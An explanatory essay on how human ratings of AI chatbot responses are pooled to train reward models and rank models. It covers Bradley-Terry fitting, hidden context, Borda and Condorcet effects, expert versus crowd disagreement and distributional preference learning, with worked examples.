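# When raters judge different features of the same AI response

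## How ratings of AI responses are collected and pooled

Companies that build AI chat models pay people, called raters, to judge what the models write. A rater reads a prompt and two or more responses to it, then marks which response is better. Developers collect tens of thousands of these judgments and use them to train models to write more of what raters prefer, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and to rank finished models against one another. The practice is still current. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 lists "preference selection" among the jobs the company gives to paid crowd workers.

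Some training needs no raters because answers can be checked directly. In mathematics, for example, developers can pair a correct answer with an incorrect one, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method. Human judgment is needed when no such check exists, as with advice or stories. Raters usually compare responses, because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. A comparison shows only that one response is better than the other, and both may be wrong.

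A response also has many features, meaning properties that can affect a judgment, such as accuracy, tone, length, formatting and safety. The rater gives one overall verdict, so two raters can prefer the same response for unrelated reasons, or prefer different responses without contradicting each other on any feature.

Pooling means combining ratings from different raters without recording who gave which. Suppose a patient asks a chatbot how much of a medicine to take. Response A is warm and well formatted and suggests asking a pharmacist about anything unclear, but gives the wrong dose. Response B is one terse line with the right dose. A nurse notices the wrong dose and picks B. A copy editor picks A because it reads well. A safety reviewer, who is checking for missing warnings, also picks A because it mentions a pharmacist and B doesn't. The pooled training data contain two votes for A and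 one for B, but not the raters' reasons.

### Collecting the comparisons

Much of the modern procedure goes back to InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes hiring about 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test. For each prompt, a rater ranked between four and nine responses, which produced between six and 36 pairwise comparisons. The raters also filled in a form about the responses, with questions such as whether a response made things up or gave harmful advice, but the formula for training the reward model used only the rankings.

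Raters on this team agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. They would have agreed about half the time by chance, so they shared a good deal of judgment but also disagreed often, and their conflicting ratings went into the same pool. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness to the user first in training but asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the same person could reasonably have judged the same response differently at the two stages.

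Later projects use more raters per pair and filter the results. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a project for the chip maker NVIDIA, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected about 40,000 comparisons from more than 6,400 raters. Three to five people independently rated each pair on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better) and explained their rating in a sentence or two. The team kept the three ratings that agreed most and discarded the rest as outliers. It then averaged those three, or discarded the pair if they were more than two points apart.

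If the nurse gives +3, the copy editor −2 and the safety reviewer −1 on the patient's question, that rule discards the pair because the ratings are too far apart. If two more raters who like A's layout then give −2 each, the three ratings that agree most are the −2s, so the nurse's rating is dropped as an outlier and the final label is "A is better". Under the project's guidelines, raters skip requests for medical advice, so this pair would not have reached that stage, but one with an error in a chemistry answer could have. Wang and colleagues report very high agreement in the finished data, 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and attribute it partly to the filtering. The figure therefore measures agreement among the ratings that were kept, which is not quite the same as agreement among all the ratings collected.

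When raters use a graded scale, developers also often discard the strength of each preference before training. Lambert notes that Anthropic's early work on Claude used an eight-step scale but reduced each rating to which response the rater preferred.

### Turning votes into a score

A reward model is a language model that developers have adapted to put out a single number, a score for a response. To fit it they need a rule that connects scores to choices, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, the probability that a rater prefers A is

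P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Equal scores give a probability of one half. Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.5. The gap is 0.7, exp(−0.7) is about 0.50, and 1/1.50 is 0.67, so the model predicts that A will win two times in three. Scores of 101.2 and 100.5 would give exactly the same prediction. Only the difference matters, as Lambert stresses in *Lecture 2* of a course built on the textbook, and a score of 1.2 means nothing on its own.

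Fitting runs the formula backwards. Developers start from the votes and look for the scores that make those votes most probable. Each comparison contributes a loss of −log P(winner over loser), and training pushes the total down. Take the three votes on the patient's question:

| Gap in favour of A | Predicted chance that A wins | Total loss over the three votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.08 |
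| 0.69 | 0.67 | 1.91 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 2.38 |

A gap of 2 fits the votes of the two raters who chose A but makes the nurse's vote unlikely, so the loss goes up. The best gap is 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), where the predicted chance equals A's actual share of the votes. The formula would give the same answer for one rater who chose A two times out of three, so the gap doesn't show whether the votes came from three people with firm, opposed views or one person who couldn't decide.

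A real reward model can't set the score gap separately for each pair of responses, because it uses one set of parameters for all prompts. Training therefore has to find features of the text that correlate with winning. If tidy, friendly responses win across thousands of prompts, tidiness and friendliness will raise the scores of responses that no rater has seen. A feature's weight is how much the score changes when the feature changes by a fixed amount, and raters' judgments have weights in the same sense. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on score differences and adds that the score represents whatever aspects of the response the raters were using. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert lists what goes into that score, including helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, along with the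 rater's own psychology and culture.

The reward model receives the prompt and the responses, but not the rater's occupation or the information that one rater checked doses while another checked headings. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rating but isn't given to the model. They prove that, under hidden context, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by the Borda count, a voting rule.

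### Putting the score to work

The simplest way to train with a reward model is rejection sampling. A chat model writes perhaps 10 to 30 responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and developers train the chat model further on the best ones. If the candidates are A and B, and raters preferred A by two to one, A has the higher score and gets picked every time rather than two times in three.

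Reinforcement learning does this more gradually. The chat model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the chat model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Because the score is only a stand-in for what people want, developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the starting model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, gives this as the standard objective. If β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal solution multiplies the starting odds of A against B by exp(gap/β). With a score gap of 0.69 and a β of 0.1, that factor is about 1,000. Actual training may stop short of the ideal, but it can still turn a modest majority among raters into a nearly fixed tendency in the model.

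Public leaderboards use the same formula to score whole models. On the website Arena (formerly LMArena), a visitor types a prompt, reads responses from two anonymous models and votes for one. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site then fits a Bradley-Terry score for each model to all the votes, with an extension that adjusts for style. Its operators evidently know that a vote mixes several things, since LMArena describes work on splitting preference into tone, helpfulness, formatting and emotional resonance.

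### Three ways a feature can fail to reach the label

The wrong dose did not affect the copy editor's vote for A, which could have happened in three ways. The copy editor may not have looked at the dose, may have read it without being able to tell it was wrong, or may have known it was wrong and chosen A anyway, assuming that the patient would read the packet or that the job was to judge the writing. All three cases produce the same label, but each needs a different fix.

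Non-attendance means ignoring a feature altogether, rather than noticing it and giving it a low weight. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which tracked raters' reading with a mouse-tracking interface, raises the possibility that people who read only part of a response overlook something relevant, although in its data reading less did not go with more disagreement. If the copy editor skipped the dose, the solution is to change the task by asking directly about the dose, highlighting it, or allowing more time. Expertise alone won't help, since a nurse who skims will miss the dose too.

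A rater who looked at the dose but couldn't judge it needs a reference book or permission to search the web, or needs to be replaced by someone with the right training. Highlighting the dose wouldn't help this rater and might do harm, if the rater takes a precise figure as a sign of competence. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that raters may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Hiring more raters who can't tell a safe dose from a dangerous one doesn't help either, because the average of a hundred such ratings will be very stable but contain no information about the dose.

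If a rater assessed the dose but didn't care about it, the rater had the necessary attention and knowledge, and the label reflects a real preference. Someone has to decide whether that preference should count, and either write the decision into the instructions or keep different raters' judgments separate. The problem remains even when the raters are experts. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) attributes disagreement among mental-health experts who rated AI responses to differences in their clinical philosophies, and concludes that averaging cannot settle it.

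This last case is not always clear-cut, because a rater's indifference to a feature can come from reading the question differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. A copy editor who takes it to mean "supportive" has answered a different question from the nurse, and Ghafouri and colleagues would reword the question before treating the split as a clash of values. Much of their approach is to test whether a rater gives the same answer twice and to exclude or downweight answers that look arbitrary. They concede that this test can't catch a rater who misreads the question the same way every time. It would presumably also miss a rater who never looks at a feature such as the dose, because they would ignore it both times.

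The HelpSteer3 guidelines are designed to help raters notice errors, judge them, and decide how much they matter, though raters may not always follow them. Raters score correctness separately and tick a box if a response contains incorrect information, which prompts them to look for errors. They may use a search engine, and those who rate science questions must hold a relevant degree, which helps them judge correctness. The guidelines also rank correctness above clarity, and clarity above length, so raters know which matters more.

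Researchers disagree about pooled ratings. Some hold that they still recover a common quality. Others argue that the pooled score matches no actual rater's judgment, or that it favours whichever features are easiest to notice. Still others want to score each feature separately or model raters separately. Who is right depends largely on whether raters look at different parts of a response, whether raters with different backgrounds give different reasons, where one feature has dominated the ratings and why, and whether separate scores actually measure separate features.

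## The view that pooled ratings recover a common quality

On the most favourable account of pooling, a response has an overall quality that partly determines every rater's verdict, and the rest of each verdict is error. One rater overlooks the dose in the response, another is tired, and a third favours bullet points. If the errors go in different directions, collecting enough verdicts cancels them out. Ghafouri and colleagues criticise current practice but accept that pooling works when raters understand the question in the same way, hold stable views and answer through an interface that doesn't distort their choices. They think many rating tasks plausibly meet these conditions, particularly those where one response is clearly better.

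One objection is that the nurse and the copy editor are judging different features, not making errors about one quality. A good reply comes from the Bradley-Terry formula.

### Averaging raters who judge different features

Let Δ1, Δ2 and so on stand for how far response A exceeds response B on each feature, and let w1, w2 and so on be a rater's weights on those features. The rater's lean towards A is the weighted sum

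d = w1Δ1 + w2Δ2 + …

If the rater chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model, d takes the place of the score gap in the formula. Plotted against d, the probability of picking A traces an S-shaped curve, but near the middle the curve is almost a straight line with a slope of one quarter:

P(A over B) ≈ 1/2 + d/4

For a lean of 0.5, the exact probability is 0.622 and the straight-line approximation gives 0.625. For a lean of 1, the exact probability is 0.731 and the approximation gives 0.75, so it is becoming less accurate.

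The average choice probability across all raters is 1/2 plus a quarter of their average lean. That average lean equals the lean of a single rater whose weight on each feature is the average of everyone's weights. A reward model fitted to the pooled votes reproduces the average choice probability, so its score gap is close to the average lean. The model therefore learns the average of the raters' weights.

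Suppose the patient's next question is how to store the medicine, and two responses, C and D, differ only a little. C is one unit better than D on accuracy, half a unit worse on layout and half a unit better on warnings. Each rater gives one feature a weight of 0.6 and ignores the other two.

| Rater | Feature attended to | C minus D on that feature | Lean towards C | Chance of choosing C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
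| Nurse | Accuracy | +1 | 0.6 | 0.646 |
| Copy editor | Layout | −0.5 | −0.3 | 0.426 |
| Safety reviewer | Warnings | +0.5 | 0.3 | 0.574 |
| Average | | | 0.2 | 0.549 |

A single rater who gave all three features a weight of 0.2 would also lean towards C by 0.2, and would choose it with probability 0.550. The best argument for pooling is that the pooled votes of three people who each ignored two features are almost indistinguishable from the votes of one person who considered all three.

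The averages depend on who is on the panel. Adding two more copy editors raises the weight on layout to 0.36 and lowers the other two to 0.12, which is just enough to eliminate C's lead. A feature that no rater attends to gets a weight of zero, however many raters there are.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, turn the approximation into a guarantee. They give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and use a parameter for how decisively users act on differences in utility. They show that the pooled win rate lies between two linear functions of the users' average utilities, which get closer together as choices become less decisive. With the parameter at 1, a user facing the largest possible difference picks the better response 73% of the time. At this setting, the best available response has at most 1.17 times the average utility of the one that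 wins the pooled vote. This limit approaches 1, meaning no loss, as preferences weaken, but it reaches 6.4 with the parameter at 5, so averaging can go badly wrong when preferences are strong. The guarantee applies to picking the top response, or the top model on a leaderboard, but not to training with a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, even when raters differ widely, pooling ranks responses by their average utility if raters' departures from that average are independent from one response to the next and have the same distribution for each. Slips and tiredness fit this condition fairly well, but the copy editor doesn't, because that rater's departures depend on the layout. The case for pooling noisy raters is therefore more general than the case for pooling specialists, which requires the differences to be small.

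### Why crude averages do well

The finding that a crude average can beat careful individuals is much older than RLHF. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) reviewed five studies in which people predicted an outcome from several numerical cues, such as a student's grades from test scores and peer ratings. He compared their predictions with those of a formula that put the cues on a common scale and added them with equal weights. In a study of graduate students at the University of Illinois, the average judge's predictions correlated 0.33 with the students' actual grades, and the formula's correlated 0.60. For later faculty ratings at the University of Oregon, the correlations were 0.19 and 0.48. The formula beat the average judge in all five studies, and in the Illinois study none of the 80 judges beat it.

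This is partly because exact weights matter less than one might expect. If X and Y are unrelated cues on the same scale, the totals X + 2Y and 2X + Y still correlate at 0.80. Dawes concluded that people are good at knowing which cues matter and in which direction, but bad at combining them. If that holds for AI responses, a panel's average weights needn't be ideal, as long as each relevant feature gets some weight in the right direction.

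These studies averaged cues, though, not people, so they are only indirect evidence about pooling raters. A mathematical result in one of Dawes's footnotes does apply to raters. If several sets of scores on a common scale each correlate positively with the truth, their average correlates with it better than the separate sets do on average. Suppose three raters' scores each correlate at 0.4 with a response's real quality and at 0.2 with one another. Their average then correlates at 0.59 with quality. If their scores instead correlate at 0.9 with one another, the average reaches only 0.41. The gain comes from raters making different mistakes, which favours a panel of a nurse, a copy editor and a safety reviewer over a panel of three copy editors.

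The panel's pooled rating is more accurate than its typical member's, but not necessarily more accurate than its best member's. On a question about doses, the nurse alone might well do better. The arithmetic also works only if there is a true value for the scores to correlate with. Dawes had grades and diagnoses, but nobody has anything comparable for most rated AI responses.

Dawes reports another result that bears on reward models. A formula fitted to a judge's past predictions usually predicted outcomes better than the judge did. In the Illinois study, the correlation with outcomes rose from 0.33 to 0.50. Most of the benefit seems to have come from consistency rather than from anything special about the judge, because formulas with random weights of the correct sign did about as well. The usual explanation had been that the formula applied the judge's approach without the judge's inconsistency.

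### How much disagreement is noise within one person?

Asking the same person twice directly tests how consistent raters of AI responses are. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, had participants compare two responses to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. The chatbot had written one response with access to facts about the participant and the other without. Three days later, ten participants judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68.0%. The rate was 73.9% for responses they had first called "much better" and 58.6% for those they had called "slightly better".

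A person who picks a favourite response 80% of the time will repeat a choice with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two people with identical tastes who are equally inconsistent would also agree 68% of the time. That is close to the 72.6% agreement among the InstructGPT raters and within the 60–75% range that *DMoERM* (2024) gives as typical for human preference labels. If people agree with each other about as often as they agree with themselves, differences in taste explain little of their disagreement. The figures also suggest that the straight-line approximation is tolerable, since an 80% preference corresponds to a lean of about 1.4, for which the line gives 85%.

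The comparison is loose because the people and tasks were different. The sample of seventy-five comparisons from ten people is also small, with a margin of error of at least ten percentage points.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked at PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses out of 100. In 136 of the 683 cases where one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges, the scores were at least 15 points apart. One rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. It's hard to see what stable preference could explain that, so averaging seems right.

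However, averaging works only if the raters' errors don't lean in one direction. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful prompts were, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

Some disagreement reflects stable differences between raters rather than noise. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), eight raters scored the similarity of pairs of responses on a five-point scale. When they saw some pairs again later in the session, with the order reversed, none of their 24 repeated overall judgments moved by more than one point. Yet they agreed only modestly with one another about overall similarity and similarity of meaning. They were judging similarity rather than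 preference, and it is easier to be consistent over minutes than over three days, but the pattern is what one would expect from people with steady, differing views. A case study in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) also found that disagreement in its own labels came largely from stable tendencies of particular raters.

Much of the disagreement, whatever its source, averages out when enough ratings are pooled. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot responses, split its human ratings into random halves and estimated preferences from each. The two sets of estimates matched closely, with reliabilities of 0.975 when the adverts were labelled and 0.966 when they weren't. But both halves came from the same group of raters and would overlook the same things, so comparing different groups of raters is a better test.

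### Experts and crowd workers on the same comparisons

MultiPref, a dataset released in 2024, contains 10,461 comparisons of responses from six models. Two ordinary crowd workers and two screened experts judged each comparison on a five-point scale. The dataset records which group gave each verdict, so the groups can be compared. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) used it to examine what would change if a developer hired one group rather than the other.

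With only two raters per group, there is often no majority. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of comparisons, so any "expert verdict" on those depends on a tie-breaking rule. Jha's main analysis therefore uses only the 2,885 comparisons on which the two raters in each group agreed with each other. The groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these, counting a tie as a label, and named opposite winners on 9.2%. Jha regards 9.2% as a floor because unanimous cases are probably easier, but it isn't a strict one, since the figure for the full dataset ranges from 2.5% to 29.8% depending on the tie-breaking rule. In an older test, from *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), trained raters and members of the public gave opposite verdicts less often, on 4.5% of 209 pairs.

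Some of the 9.2% must be due to chance. If raters all had the same taste and picked their favourite 80% of the time, the figure that fits the repeat ratings above, two unanimous pairs of raters would still name opposite winners about 11% of the time. That calculation ignores ties, and Jha doesn't compare one pair of crowd workers with another, which would give a proper baseline. Even so, a 9.2% reversal rate is not enough to show that experts and crowds want different things.

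Another of Jha's results fits the noise explanation less well. If the groups differed only by chance, they should differ less when one model is much better than the other. They didn't. Jha sorted the comparisons into thirds by the gap in quality between the two models, and the groups' labels differed on 48.1%, 50.3% and 51.4% of them, going from the closest matches to the most lopsided. (These rates are higher because they include comparisons that needed a tie-breaking rule.)

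Jha then ranked the six models once from the experts' labels and once from the crowd's, and the rankings were identical. In MT-Bench, an older benchmark, the two groups were the benchmark's own authors and recruited experts. They preferred opposite responses in 8.5% of 246 comparisons but still produced the same ranking of six models. Individual verdicts changed in both directions and largely cancelled out, so switching groups changed no MultiPref model's win rate by more than 2.8 percentage points.

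Jha shows that luck explains much of this apparently strong result for pooling. Two neighbouring models trade places only if the difference between their shifts exceeds the gap between them. That difference had a standard deviation of 2.6 points. The gaps on the MultiPref ranking were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points, and the pair 0.8 apart had a 38% chance of swapping. When Jha repeatedly redrew the comparisons at random, at least one model changed place in 28% of the draws.

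Fitting more models into the same range of win rates makes the gaps between them smaller. With ten models spread evenly, neighbours are 2.2 points apart and each of the nine neighbouring pairs has roughly a one in five chance of swapping places. The chance that no pair swaps is about 0.8⁹, or 0.13, which is close to Jha's result.

| Models ranked | Gap between neighbours (points) | Approximate chance that a given pair swaps | Jha's probability that at least one model moves |
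|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 0.20 | 0.86 |
| 20 | 1.1 | 0.34 | 0.9997 |

The calculation assumes that the shifts are independent and roughly bell-shaped, and six models are too few to really confirm this. Even with a probability of 0.86, most of the changes in rank would be between neighbours, and two models ten points apart would almost never swap. Pooled votes are therefore good evidence of which models are well ahead of others, whoever votes, but poor evidence of the exact order of models with close scores.

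### From rankings to single labels

Many uses of ratings depend on the individual labels. Developers often have an AI model judge responses in place of people, and justify this by how often the model agrees with human labels. Jha tested three such judges, two from the Qwen family and Google's Gemma 4, showing each the responses in both orders. On comparisons where a judge gave the same answer in both orders, all three agreed more often with the crowd than with the experts, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. A developer could therefore report higher agreement with humans by using labels from a crowd instead of experts.

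Jha first attributed this to noise in the labels, which would have meant a larger effect for steadier judges. The steadier judges showed a smaller effect, so Jha withdrew the explanation. The judges may have learned crowd preferences from their training data, but nobody has tested this. The judges were far from steady, reversing their verdicts on 23.7% to 44.6% of comparisons when the two responses swapped places.

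Reward models learn from individual labels too. Jha conjectures that they inherit the same problem but didn't train one to test this. Scattered errors partly cancel over thousands of comparisons, as they do on a leaderboard, but errors that follow a feature don't. A leaderboard adds up wins over every kind of prompt, so a model that loses a vote about doses may gain one about layout and end up where it started. A reward model, however, has to score the particular answer about the dose. If raters who can't judge doses keep choosing the tidier response, their labels push up the scores of tidy answers with wrong doses, and the order of models on the leaderboard may not change.

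## The view that pooled ratings describe no actual rater

Averaging works well when raters differ only slightly and are unsure of their preferences. When raters have firm, opposed preferences, the pooled score may not match any actual rater. Suppose responses vary in ten independent ways, such as length and formality, and raters split 60 to 40 on each. A model that always followed the majority would match all ten preferences of only 0.6% of raters (0.6 to the tenth power). *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) makes the related point that if users are in the minority on formality, detail and communication style, a model trained on pooled preferences suits them badly in all three respects.

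### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues trace the problem to information missing from the data. They write the value of a response to a rater as u(a, z), where a is what the reward model receives and z is the hidden context, meaning anything else that affects the rating. For example, a rater may have information that the model lacks, such as the date, or developers may merge comparisons that raters made under different instructions. Raters may also want different things. A single rater may choose inconsistently, which the framework treats as random variation in z.

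The feature a rater attended to fits this definition. If the copy editor judges only the layout of the answer about medicine, z is "layout", and the reward model receives a vote for A without the reason. Recording raters' names wouldn't completely solve this, because the same person may check doses in the morning and skim in the evening. The definition is also so broad that it doesn't distinguish between a rater who skipped the dose, one who couldn't judge it and one who didn't care about it.

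### Why the fitted scores follow the Borda count

A response's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other responses. If it wins 90% of votes against one rival and 40% against the other, its Borda count is 0.65.

To prove that a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by this count, Siththaranjan and colleagues start from the best fit, where no small change to a score can reduce the loss. Nudging A's score changes the loss in proportion to the gap between A's predicted and actual win rates, averaged over all rivals. At the best fit that gap must be zero, so for every response

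average predicted win rate = average actual win rate

A response's predicted win rate rises with its score, and all responses face the same field of rivals, so a response with a higher actual win rate must have a higher score. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, this equation appeared in the work of the mathematician Ernst Zermelo before Bradley and Terry rediscovered it.

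The theorem assumes that votes are unlimited, that every pair is compared equally often, and that each response can take any score. Real reward models don't meet the last condition, because one set of parameters scores every response, and they can do worse than a Borda count. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a construction by Ge and colleagues in which the score must be a weighted sum of a response's features. The best fit then ranks one response above another that every rater prefers, which a Borda count would never do.

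### When most raters judge tone

Suppose 60% of raters judge only tone and 40% judge only accuracy. Response A has a slightly better tone than B but is wrong.

| Raters | Feature judged | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Tone | 1 | 0.9 | A |
| 40% | Accuracy | 0 | 1 | B |
| Average | | 0.60 | 0.94 | A, by 60% to 40% |

If every rater reliably picks the response they value more, A wins 60% of the votes and the Bradley-Terry model gives it a lead of 0.41 (the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4). But B has a far higher expected utility, which is its average value across raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that ordinary least-squares regression on numerical values would recover expected utility. Training on votes doesn't recover it, because each vote counts the same however large a difference the rater sees.

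Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Because these users are the majority, their mild annoyance outweighs the minority's great need for the information. The researchers add that accounting for how strongly people feel is also risky, because it gives more influence to people with extreme preferences.

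No method of training on the same votes can fix this. Suppose half the raters prefer B and half prefer A. The first half might gain 3 from getting B while the second half lose 1, or the first half might gain 1 while the second half lose 3. B is the better choice in the first case and the worse choice in the second, but the votes are 50–50 in both. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this example to prove that comparisons alone can't always identify expected utility. A graded scale gives some of the missing information. If the tone raters mark A as slightly better (−1) and the accuracy raters mark B as much better (+3), the average is +0.6, in favour of B. Developers lose that information when they reduce the grades to wins and losses.

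The example also depends on raters choosing without noise. If every accuracy rater chooses B, A wins only if more than five in six tone raters choose it, even though they score A only 0.1 higher than B. If raters instead choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with the values in the table as their scores, tone raters pick A 52% of the time and accuracy raters 27%. B then wins with 58% of the votes, as the averaging argument for pooling predicts.

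Real raters probably fall somewhere in between. The repeat ratings of answers to people's own ChatGPT questions correspond to raters picking their favourite about 71% of the time when it seems slightly better and 85% when it seems much better. If the tone raters pick A 71% of the time and the accuracy raters pick B 85% of the time, A gets 49% of the votes. The pooled ratings would then make the two responses look nearly equal, though one is far better on average.

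The average of 0.94 is also open to question, because it counts a unit of tone as equal to a unit of accuracy and uses the tone raters' values without adjustment. If those raters never checked the facts, they would presumably value A much less once told it was wrong.

### Majorities that form a cycle

Pooling can also produce a pattern that no single score can fit. This can happen when three equal groups of raters rank the same three responses by different features.

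| Share of raters | Feature judged | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| One third | Accuracy | X, Y, Z |
| One third | Tone | Y, Z, X |
| One third | Safety | Z, X, Y |

X beats Y by two to one, because the accuracy and safety raters prefer X. Y beats Z and Z beats X by the same margin. Every rater has a consistent ranking, but the majority preferences form a cycle, a paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the 18th century. Each response wins two thirds of the votes against one rival and one third against the other, so all three Borda counts are one half and the fitted scores are equal.

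*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) works through the same pattern of votes. A two-thirds majority calls for a score gap of 0.69, so the gaps from X to Y, Y to Z and Z back to X would have to add up to 2.08. But those three gaps add up to zero for any set of scores. The reward model therefore does best by predicting a 50% chance for every pair, although no rater is indifferent between any two responses. Its loss is 0.69 per vote, the same as if it had learned nothing. A model that could predict each pair separately would still have a loss of 0.64, so a developer could easily mistake the cycle for ordinary noise.

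A reward model can avoid some cycles by treating different responses as identical. Dong and colleagues split its excess loss into the part caused by this and the part caused by forcing inconsistent majorities into one score. A more detailed internal representation of the responses reduces the first part but tends to increase the second. In experiments on joke ratings, sushi ratings and MT-Bench, the total excess loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. Making a reward model more sensitive to tone, accuracy and safety therefore doesn't necessarily make its single score fit better.

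The three-way tie also breaks if someone adds a paraphrase of Z that every rater finds exactly as good as Z. Y then beats two responses by two to one and X loses to two by the same margin, so the Borda counts become 0.56 for Y, 0.50 for each version of Z and 0.44 for X, even though no rater's preferences have changed. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* treats this sensitivity as a particular problem for language models, which easily produce many versions of the same answer.

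Even without a cycle, the response with the highest Borda count can lose a direct vote. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, response P beats both Q and R with 60% of the votes, while Q beats R with 90%. Q's large win over R gives it a higher Borda count than P, 0.65 to 0.60. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the fact that the Borda count can override a majority among the known faults that RLHF inherits from it.

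Developers can reverse the result without intending to. Many take a majority vote on each pair of responses before training, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* notes that this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. P wins both of its contests, so it comes first under the Copeland rule.

### Cycles within one rater

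One person can produce a cycle alone. *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (May, 1954) applied Condorcet's paradox to an individual who judges by several criteria. May asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. The partners' rankings on intelligence, looks and wealth followed the same pattern as the rankings of X, Y and Z above. Seventeen students chose in a cycle. *Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory* (Moscati, 2004) recounts May's explanation that they picked whichever partner was better on two of the three criteria.

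Carelessness could also produce cycles, but it should produce them in both directions. Bar-Hillel and Margalit, in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, point out that all 17 cycles went in the direction May's explanation predicts. They add that 21 of the other 45 students ranked the partners by intelligence, much as a rater might judge every response by accuracy.

Many cycles seem to result from carelessness. Moscati describes a 1957 study in which the sociologist Arnold Rose asked 74 students which crime was more serious in every pair from a list of 13, then repeated the test two months later. The students produced 341 cycles the first time and 336 the second, but over 90% of the original cycles did not recur. May's evidence was fairly thin. The choices were hypothetical, and students couldn't call two partners equal, which some economists blamed for the result.

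If May was right, a conscientious rater who compares responses on accuracy, tone and safety, and picks the one that is better on two of them, may have no single score for a reward model to recover. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) similarly traces cycles in preference data to different attributes dominating different comparisons. Fitting separate weights for each rater wouldn't capture such a cycle, because a weighted sum always ranks responses consistently.

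### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which a reward model gives each response a range of possible scores rather than one. One version produces a mean and a spread, and another divides the probability among ten fixed scores. The chance that raters prefer response A to response B is the chance that a score drawn from A's range is higher than one drawn from B's. The model is trained to maximize the probability of the observed votes. Responses that divide raters should end up with wide ranges.

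The method also measures how much hidden context a dataset contains. This measure, r², is the share of the total variation in scores that comes from differences between responses. The rest comes from the spread within each response's range, so a low r² suggests that something important is missing from the data.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on a dataset from Anthropic. Raters had chosen the more helpful and honest response for half of it, and the less harmful response for the other half. At first, models trained on the pooled data could infer from the prompt which instruction applied, because most prompts in the harmlessness half were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data under the opposite instruction. This made the hidden context unusually strong and meant that many of the labels didn't come from human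 raters. When GPT-3.5 used the same instruction as the original raters, its choices matched theirs 63% of the time.

The version with a mean and a spread had an r² of 0.53 on the pooled data, compared with 0.89 on helpfulness alone and 0.77 on harmlessness alone. The other version also had its lowest r² on the pooled data, at 0.41, compared with 0.63 on helpfulness and 0.53 on harmlessness. The method therefore detected the missing instruction without any information about it.

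The researchers then gave the reward models pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. The "cautious" scores in the table are the 1st percentile of a response's scores instead of the average.

| Score used | Training data | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
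| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, average | Pooled | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | Pooled | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores, average | Pooled | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten scores, cautious | Pooled | 13.4% | 66.2% |

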